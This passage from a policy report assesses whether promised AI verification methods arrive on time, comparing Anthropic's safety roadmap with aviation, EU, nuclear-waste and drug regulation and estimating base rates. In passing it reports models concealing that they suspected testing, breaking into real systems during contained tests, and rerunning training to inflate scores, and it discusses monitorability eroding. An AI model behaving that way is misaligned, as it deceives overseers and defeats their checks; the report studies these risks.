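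Even a perfect version could show only that the warehouse cart runs the network the reviewer examined, not that the network recognises people through dust.

#### Alignment assessments

Anthropic's alignment goal most resembled the promises in this report's earlier sections, including Amodei's aim of detecting most model problems by 2027. The company wanted interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its assessments. It also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by checking whether its assessments could catch models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

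Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, include evidence from interpretability. It does not say whether this evidence met the standard it had set. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the evidence sometimes did, since natural language autoencoders revealed that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic also tested its arguments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It has since retired the goal while it considers which goals would be most useful for alignment.

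Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor predictor of where it would fall short. It had "moderate" confidence in the interpretability work and "high" confidence in everything else. The shortfall it admits is in the testing of its arguments, which seems to be among the work it had "high" confidence in.

### Whether a clear test helps

The apparent pattern in these results, that engineering goals do better than research goals, doesn't fit the details well. Anthropic finished automated red-teaming almost three months early, even though it had described it as "a research problem". Work on the inventory for the isolated environment was closer to ordinary engineering, but it fell behind schedule.

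Whether a goal had a clear test separates the goals somewhat better. Anyone could tell what would count as beating the human jailbreakers, whereas "thoroughly" and "meaningful signal" can mean almost anything. But the inventory also had a fairly clear endpoint, and it was late because Anthropic changed its priorities. People may also write clear tests mainly for problems they already expect to solve, and Anthropic said it had a technical path in mind for red-teaming. A goal without a test can rarely be judged "met" without qualification, however well the work goes. The pattern is only a plausible guess, since it rests on eight goals from one company, but it is more certain that a clear test lets outsiders see a failure.

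That matters because Anthropic both sets these goals and grades them. It deserves credit for keeping the old wording and dates online, which makes the table possible, but outsiders still have to take its word for most of the outcomes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Schuett's argument that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own policies because pausing development is so expensive. Schuett proposes an internal audit team to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

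Three of the eight goals concern methods for checking a learned system and could be included in the base rate. Red-teaming and inference verification would count as on time, and the alignment assessments as not fully delivered. Anthropic set these three goals six to eleven months before their deadlines, while DARPA's programmes ran for about four years, so a combined rate would make the longer promises look more reliable than they were.

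### What today's risk arguments rest on

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published an early trial of the affirmative case it had put off until a later safety level. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The model had not reached the threshold that would have required such a report, so no decision under the policy depended on it. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* describes the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

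*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes work that took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and examined nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. It reports that the usual combination of arguments from inability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. Working with a model in real use also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

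METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. METR (2025) received the full text, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place the model below the threshold. For a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It also used its own measurements of how long a task the models can complete.

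This access let METR examine reasoning that the public cannot see. But most of the unpublished evidence came from Anthropic, so this kind of review is better at finding weak arguments than at finding problems the company has missed. METR, then called ARC Evals, also advised on Anthropic's original policy. The 2026 policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one in other cases.

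When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing sabotage reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It did this because it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. One of these reports covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used heavily for its own coding and data generation but offered to only some customers. The report considers, for example, whether the model could alter the results of AI safety research.

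In 2023 Anthropic expected that an affirmative case would need advances in interpretability. Anthropic (2026) now bases its claim of very low sabotage risk on its alignment assessments and monitoring, with interpretability as one source of evidence. This argument depends less on future research than the one it planned, but it relies on tests that models may learn to recognise and manipulate, as the company's policy acknowledges. Anthropic made its statement on the roadmap in February, before it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems. A reviewer should now ask the company to address the attacks as evidence.

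Anthropic thinks that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. Comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development is due on 1 January 2027, but a broad security upgrade is not due until July. Systematic alignment audits are still on its list of what should be in place, but in October it retired its goal of having them by a set date and did not replace it.

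## How regulators have treated evidence promised for later

When safeguards for its most capable models were not ready, Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Regulators have faced similar delays for decades. They can hold a product back until the evidence arrives, postpone the rule that requires the evidence, or let the product go ahead without it. Aviation and European AI law provide recent examples, and American nuclear power and medicine provide older ones with longer records.

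### Aviation: the product waited

Aviation authorities approve conventional flight software largely by checking how engineers developed it. The engineers write down what the software must do, divide this into smaller requirements, and show that every piece of code serves one of them. They cannot do this for a neural network, whose individual weights do not correspond to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) concluded that existing methods could not cover the learned parts of a system, and called for a new approach, "learning assurance", which would check the data, the training and the trained network.

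Flight testing can't supply the missing evidence for the most critical functions. On a large airliner, European rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flying alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours.

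EASA worked on the problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a network that finds runways in camera images. Engineers often draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of each stage. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), EASA and Daedalean added a middle section for learning, which turns the V into a W:

1. Developers define the conditions in which the network must work, such as types of runway, weather and light, and collect pictures that cover them.
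2. They train the network and measure its accuracy on pictures they kept out of the training.
3. They convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not changed its answers.
4. They test the complete system against the original requirements.

The W-shaped process sets out what developers should check, but some checks still lacked good methods. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) lists open problems from this work, including how to detect unintended behaviour, recognise abnormal inputs and assess robustness.

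#### The dates

EASA's 2020 roadmap included what EASA labelled an industry forecast, with the first approvals of machine learning in 2025, single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous airliners in 2035. EASA's own goals were to publish guidance in 2021 for systems that assist a human (Level 1), in 2022 for systems that work as a partner (Level 2) and in 2024 for more autonomous systems (Level 3).

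EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) kept 2025 as the date for the first approvals and said they could come earlier. But it moved single-pilot airliners to about 2035 and autonomous ones to 2050 or later, so the date for autonomous airliners had slipped by at least fifteen years in three years. EASA called the 2035 date a prediction, "not a formal target", and said the earlier timeline had at least pushed it to produce guidance quickly. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025.

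#### What manufacturers could do meanwhile

Manufacturers could apply for approval, and EASA told Avionics International (2020) that it had received the first formal applications in 2019. EASA could also set special conditions, one-off requirements for a feature that the existing rules don't cover, and by 2023 it was already using its draft guidance in this way. But until EASA was satisfied with the evidence, a manufacturer could not put a learned component into service in a certified aircraft and had to use conventional software, much as the developers of ACAS Xu continued to work on their lookup table.

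*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) warned that an agreed industry standard could take many years. As a quicker route, it proposed certifying less critical functions under the existing rules.

#### What happened

EASA published its Level 1 guidance on time, in December 2021. The Level 2 guidance was due in 2022, but EASA released a draft in February 2023 and the final version in March 2024. It had also postponed the Level 3 guidance from 2024 to 2025. The next version of its guidance did not come out until June 2026, as a proposal (EASA, 2026).

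The industry standard fell further behind schedule. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, began work on the document, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983, in 2019 with its American counterpart, SAE International. In February 2021, Gabreau and colleagues, who were leading the European side, showed a schedule with a first issue in 2022 and a second in 2024. In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) forecast the first public version for the second quarter of 2025. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) moved the date to June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved it to the third quarter of 2026.

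The standard is still a draft in December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December. If EUROCAE meets that target, the standard will be four years late. For more than two years, its developers have expected to finish within about twelve months.

Part of the delay came from trying to get a whole industry to agree. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most critical functions, because it goes no higher than level C on aviation's assurance scale, which runs from A (the strictest) to E. On a large passenger aircraft, software whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A, but EUROCAE notes that on many small aircraft such software may need only level C. The standard could therefore cover a runway detector on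 a small private plane but not on an airliner.

EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal due in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those requirements.

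The forecast of a first approval in 2025 appears to have failed. In a summary of its AI work for a conference in September 2026, EASA listed guidance, research and a proposed rule, but no approved product. It described AI that assists aircrew as something the industry was exploring. EASA has declined to discuss individual applications, so it may have approved a minor function without much publicity. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still finds uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

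None of these delays put an unproven network in charge of a passenger flight, but they left airlines and passengers without any learned systems that would have made flying safer.

### The EU AI Act: the law waited

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and resistant to attack, including by adversarial inputs. These systems include those that rank job applicants, assess credit or control the safety functions of machinery. The Act does not specify how robust a system must be or how to measure robustness. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to supply that detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply.

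In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices. This schedule would have given companies at least fifteen months to apply the standards.

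Until the duties began, companies could sell high-risk systems without meeting them, although data protection, discrimination and product safety laws still applied. The Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, so each month of delay can exempt more systems.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. That October they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or on a backstop date at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as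 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare for requirements nobody had written down. Only large firms could pay lawyers to guess at them, and inspectors would have had no common basis for judging compliance. Critics could reply that the standards were always optional. A company can show by other means that it meets the Act, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. Postponement also rewards companies that did not prepare over those that did.

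The fixed dates improve on the Commission's proposal in one respect. Companies help write the standards, and under the proposal slow work on a standard could have postponed their own duties. Now the duties begin on a set day even if the standards are late again. But legislators have moved the dates once, and companies may reasonably expect them to do so again. The postponement did not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

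### US nuclear waste: licensing went on

American utilities built most of their nuclear reactors when the country had no permanent place to put spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it would not keep licensing reactors without reasonable confidence that the waste would be disposed of safely in due course. Two years later a federal appeals court told the NRC to examine whether a disposal solution would exist by 2007 to 2009, when the licences in the case would expire.

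The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its "waste confidence" findings in 1984. It found that deep underground disposal was technically feasible and that plants could store their spent fuel safely for at least 30 years after their licences expired. It also had reasonable assurance that at least one repository would open by 2007–2009. Congress had already told the Department of Energy to start collecting the spent fuel by the end of January 1998.

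| Year of finding | When a repository would be available | Safe storage after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | Within the first quarter of the 21st century | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The NRC continued to license reactors and renew licences based on these findings. Anyone who opposed a licence because the waste had nowhere to go was told that the NRC had already settled the matter by a general rule.

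In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for the repository, but the state fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. In December of that year the NRC replaced its forecast date for the repository with "when necessary". Because the new forecast set no deadline, no delay could have forced the NRC to reconsider.

In June 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 2010 findings in *New York v. NRC*. The judges said that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". They required the agency to study what would happen if a repository never opened. They also found that it had not properly examined the risks of leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep spent fuel.

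The NRC stopped issuing final licences and renewals that relied on the findings for about two years. In 2014 it issued a new rule, based on a study of storing spent fuel for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another century, and indefinitely. Licensing then resumed, and the court upheld the new approach in 2016. The NRC no longer needed to predict when a repository would open, because it had examined the consequences of never having one. Critics still doubted some of its assumptions, such as the survival of institutions to look after the fuel.

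In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office counted about 86,000 tonnes of spent fuel at 75 plant sites. By then the government had paid utilities about $9 billion in damages because the Department of Energy had failed to collect the fuel. Taxpayers bore that cost, so it put little pressure on the NRC, which issued the licences but could not build a repository.

California, by contrast, banned new nuclear plants in 1976 until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of the waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and it is still in force. The ban has kept new plants from adding to California's waste, but it has not visibly sped up work on a repository.

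### US drug approval: the product went first

A drug company normally has to show that a new medicine helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, which can take many years. During the AIDS epidemic, patients with no other treatment argued that they could not wait, and in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a shrinking tumour may mean that a patient will live longer, but often it does not.

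The missing evidence must come from a confirmatory trial that tests for the real benefit. Each company agrees to a completion date for its trial and can sell the drug in the meantime. If the trial fails or the company does not carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 accelerated approvals. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and for 35 of those (34 per cent) the trials were past their original completion date. Some of the 104 approvals were recent and their trials were not yet due, so the share of trials that finish late could be higher. Public insurers had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

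Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff looked at the results of trials in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). They followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017:

- The FDA converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval.
- Companies or the FDA withdrew 10 (22 per cent).
- The remaining 7 (15 per cent) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

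Only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. At least nine therefore gained regular approval without showing either, usually because the FDA accepted another surrogate. These approvals match the category of AI promises delivered in narrower form.

Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results released in 2019 from a trial with about 1,700 women showed no benefit, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Early approval had made the trial harder to run, because American women could get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk receiving a placebo. Most participants came from other countries.

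In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, and gave its maker, Biogen, about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Pressure came instead from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, which refused in 2022 to pay for the drug outside approved trials. Biogen dropped Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so the promised evidence never arrived, but few patients had taken the drug.

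In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on their progress every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. It is too early to tell how much the law will reduce delays, but companies now have a reason to recruit patients for confirmatory trials before approval.

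### What kept up the pressure to deliver

A deadline worked best when the people who could speed up the evidence also suffered from its absence.

| Arrangement | Who could speed up the evidence | Who bore most of the cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation approval | Manufacturers, with EASA | Manufacturers, who could not sell the function |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies, with companies taking part | People whom high-risk systems affect |
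| Waste confidence | Congress and the Department of Energy | Taxpayers and communities near the plants |
| Accelerated approval before the 2022 law | Drug companies | Patients and insurers |
| Accelerated approval when a trial must start first | Drug companies | Drug companies until the trial starts, then patients and insurers |

Aviation put the most direct pressure on manufacturers, and Gabreau and colleagues counted more than 500 engineers and scientists in the group writing the standard, but the standard was still years late. Strong incentives can bring people to work on a problem, but they can't guarantee that it can be solved by a given date. In aviation, they did ensure that the delay cost money without reducing safety.

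Under the waste confidence findings, the NRC could protect its licences from a missed date by issuing a new one. This changed only when the court asked what would happen if a repository was never built. In enforcement, accelerated approval falls between aviation and nuclear waste, because the FDA could in theory take a drug off the market but often waited years to do so. By then patients and doctors had come to rely on the drug, and the company had revenue to defend. The FDA has the most power before approval, and it uses that power when it asks for the confirmatory trial to start first.

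Only some of these dates belong in a base rate for AI verification. The aviation standard describes a way of assuring learned systems and was due in 2022, so it counts as late. EASA's Level 1 guidance counts as on time if the scorer includes guidance. The forecast of a first approval in 2025 depended partly on the same work, so scoring it separately could count one delay twice. The AI Act standards are a borderline case because they are more rules for using methods than methods themselves. Nuclear repositories and drug trials are useful comparisons, but they don't directly show how fast AI research moves.

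### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers already know how to run a confirmatory drug trial: they recruit patients, divide them at random and compare the results. When a trial is late, the cause is often a lack of money or effort, and a regulator can punish a company for recruiting too few patients. But proving that a frontier model will not deceive its users requires a method that nobody has invented, and a fine can't guarantee that someone will invent it. Requiring the work to be "under way" would also provide less assurance than it does for a drug trial, because a company can start an interpretability project without knowing whether it can succeed.

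Engineers know how to store spent fuel acceptably in pools and steel casks for decades. The fuel becomes less radioactive with time, and it cannot act to escape its containment. The NRC could therefore study what would happen if permanent disposal never became available. For a highly capable AI model, the nearest equivalent to a cask is a set of restrictions on what the model can do, and several models have already broken into real systems during tests that were meant to be contained. Deleting or switching off a model is easier than disposing of spent fuel, but only while the developer still controls every copy.

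Aircraft and drugs also change slowly enough that evidence arriving years later can still apply to them. The same drug is usually still on sale when a five-year trial ends. A frontier AI company may replace its best model several times in that time, and a result about the old model may not apply to the new one, as Anthropic found with its long laboratory trial.

Accelerated approval also places the main risk on patients who may benefit from the drug. A patient with a fatal illness can decide that an uncertain drug is better than none, but people harmed by a misused or uncontrolled AI model may never have used it and cannot weigh the benefit against the danger. If a drug fails, the harm usually appears one patient at a time and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas millions of copies of one model could share a fault and fail together.

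EASA, the NRC and the FDA can refuse permission before a product enters use. Most frontier AI companies need no comparable permission to release a general-purpose model, let alone to run one internally. A regulator with that power would still have to decide whether internal use counts as entering use.

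## Estimating the chance that a method arrives on time

Eight promises with deadlines about methods for checking learned systems now have outcomes clear enough to count. Five were due between one and five years after they were made. The other three, which are goals from Anthropic's roadmap, were due in less than a year.

### The combined record

"Not promised" in the table means that the original statement did not aim at that level.

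| Method | Promise and date due | Small example | Systems in real use | Good enough to carry a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | DARPA's Assured Autonomy, about 2022 | On time | Narrower form | Late |
| Certified robustness | DARPA's GARD, about 2024 | On time | Narrower form | Late |
| Interpretability | DARPA's XAI, 2021 | On time | Narrower form | Late |
| Interpretability | Anthropic's alignment assessments, October 2026 | Not promised | Narrower form | Not promised |
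| Guaranteed safe AI | ARIA's gatekeeper, end of 2027 | Abandoned | Goal changed | Goal changed |
| Learning assurance for aircraft | Industry standard ED-324, 2022 | Not promised | Not promised | Late |
| Automated red-teaming | Anthropic, January 2027 | Not promised | On time | Not promised |
| Inference verification | Anthropic, September 2026 | Not promised | On time | Not promised |

Researchers usually got a method to work on a small example by the promised date. They seldom got it to work in full on systems in real use, and none of the five promises that aimed at a safety claim reached that level on time.

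These eight promises are well-known ones rather than a random sample, and four of them come from DARPA and ARIA, agencies that exist to fund research with a high risk of failure. A company that promises a modest tool may do better. Assured Autonomy, GARD and the aviation standard also ran into the same difficulty, that nobody knows how to give strong guarantees about a large neural network, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

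Promises that are not yet due can also distort the record, because counting early successes while waiting for the failures makes it look too good. The table therefore omits OpenAI's Superalignment project, whose full goal is not due until July 2027, even though the team delivered a small example early. A strict scorer would also remove automated red-teaming, which Anthropic finished before its deadline, and the gatekeeper, which ARIA dropped before its deadline.

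### From counts to a probability

The simplest estimate divides the promises kept by the promises made. With few cases this gives absurd answers, because a record of 0 out of 5 would mean that the next promise has no chance at all. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If s of n promises arrived on time, the chance for the next one is

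(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose companies kept 1 of 8 similar promises (the numbers are invented). The estimate is then (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20 per cent, instead of the raw 12.5 per cent. The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that all success rates are equally likely. With no cases it gives 50 per cent, which is generous for a promise that depends on unsolved research. The starting assumption matters less with each new case.

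Applied to the real record, the rule gives these figures:

| Level | Promises counted | On time | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| Systems in real use | 7 | 2 | 33% |
| Good enough to carry a safety claim | 5 | 0 | 14% |

The level a method must reach affects this estimate more than any other factor. The estimated chance that a method will be able to support a safety claim on time is about a fifth of the chance that it will work on a small example by then.

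The 14 per cent is itself very uncertain. Under the rule's own assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 39 per cent, which leaves a lot of room. Reasonable changes to the scoring move the estimate too:

- If GARD promised only better defences and better tests, it was on time, and the figure becomes 2/7, or 29 per cent.
- If EASA's first guidance, which came out on schedule, also counts as a method, the figure rises to 3/8, or 38 per cent.
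- If the scorer waits for the gatekeeper's deadline, the original figure becomes 1/6, or 17 per cent.
- If the five failures contain only as much information as two independent ones, it becomes 1/4, or 25 per cent.

The counts also omit the successful forecast about PhD-level theorem proving. Including it would raise the small-example figure from 67 to 71 per cent and leave the others unchanged.

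The estimate for systems in real use depends heavily on Anthropic's short-term goals. Without them, the record is 0 of 4 and the estimate is 17 per cent. A reviewer should therefore compare a four-year promise with the longer programmes, and a six-month goal with the roadmap.

### Records from outside AI safety

Larger collections of forecasts can show whether people who predict AI progress are generally too hopeful. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from the website Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction, and forecasts made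 about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar mixture in 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

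In these records, forecasters were often about right, or too cautious, about scores on fixed tests, so the records don't support a rule that everything in AI arrives late. The Hypermind contest was an exception, as its forecasters were too optimistic about robustness in the first year. Forecasts of effects in the wider world were less accurate, sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too cautious. Getting a competent reviewer to accept a safety claim is more like one of these effects than like a test score, so good benchmark forecasts are weak grounds for trusting a predicted date for a verification method.

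Engineering projects are a closer comparison. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has warned for decades that weapons projects that begin development with immature technology tend to run later and further over budget than those that wait. It advises starting product development only after a prototype of each critical technology has worked in realistic conditions. A proof tool that has worked only on handwritten digits would not meet that standard, even though the cart manufacturer may have based its whole delivery schedule on it.

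The comparison is probably too favorable to AI verification. Engineers working on a delayed radar know what it has to detect and at what range, so they can at least measure how far it falls short, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a method meant to show that a model is honest.

### Why these promises slip

Researchers can't finish a proof until somebody has decided what to prove. Suppose the cart manufacturer and its reviewer agree on a limit for dust, and the tool proves that the network tolerates that much. If the reviewer then visits the warehouse and sees steam from a cleaning machine, the specification must also describe steam mathematically, and the two years start again. For a language model, the parties may never agree on a first version of the specification.

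AI systems also grow while researchers work on the method. The attempt to verify outputs of GPT-2 small came seven years after OpenAI released it, and a current model with a trillion weights is about 8,000 times as large. If the size that verifiers can handle doubled every year, they would need 13 years to reach a model of today's size, which would be long out of date by then. If models also doubled in size every year, the verifiers would never catch up. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, but a forecast made for present systems will usually be too optimistic.

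Attackers adapt to new defences, unlike a physical problem such as dust, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the scores in new papers is using numbers that attackers have not yet had time to lower.

Many promises also have no clear test of success, so a project can fall behind without anybody noticing. An interpretability team that aims to "understand" a model has less to count than the developers of the aviation standard, who could at least count unresolved comments. Measurement may also be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

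### A method can also stop working

A safety argument needs a method that works when somebody uses it, and some methods get worse after they arrive. The clearest case is chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI did not include it among the methods it described when announcing Superalignment in 2023. It became useful because developers had begun to train models that reason in ordinary language. A count of promised methods therefore misses some useful ones that arrive unexpectedly. These can help a plan that would accept any working method, but not one that depends on a particular proof tool.

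*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning, but warned that this monitoring might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Sixteen months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026), OpenAI researchers studied two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. They found that better basic training and some design changes improve the first ability, while later stages of training can improve the second. They call both signs imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

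In May 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute predicted that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. It then tracked them in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which is becoming a weaker guide to what the model will do.

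The estimate for a method like this should therefore multiply the chance that it arrives in time by the chance that it still works on the models in use by then. If those chances are 80 per cent and 75 per cent for a monitoring method, there is a 60 per cent chance that the safety argument can use it. A mathematical proof about a fixed network remains valid, although it stops being relevant when the developer replaces the network.

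### Whether AI research by AI changes the odds

Almost all of the record comes from years when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing share, so a developer could reasonably argue that how promises from 2017 turned out is a poor guide to 2027.

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks:

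1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This, together with Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and its proofs about software, makes it unwise to assume that a hard technical problem will take decades because such problems always have.

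Forecasts of AI research itself have also moved sharply. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only its AI systems doing its research than the world's best human team working without AI. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. From METR's figures, they calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-times speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

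The group's record suggests that its dates could be either too early or too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own earlier scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. By their own account, their later forecasts for 2026 were too slow.

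#### Where AI still struggles

Most dependent arguments require AI to invent a method, and Epoch AI tested whether it can. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to develop a new technique for training language models. It compared their results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older ideas. Fable's technique did not help.

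Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their records show they had worked out that this would inflate the result. This would be especially damaging in verification research, where a false report that a checking method works could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. People would have to check the work, which would use up some of the time AI saves. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, so the 15 per cent figure could soon be out of date.

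In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their own first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

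Some verification research is like trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has an agreed formal statement and whose proof a machine could check. AI can write faster verifiers, search for jailbreaks and prove that a program never crashes, and in each case a test shows whether it succeeded. There is no such test for defining deception or for deciding whether a world model leaves out something important. A reviewer who is told that AI will speed up a method should ask which kind of task is holding it up.

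#### How much a speed-up helps

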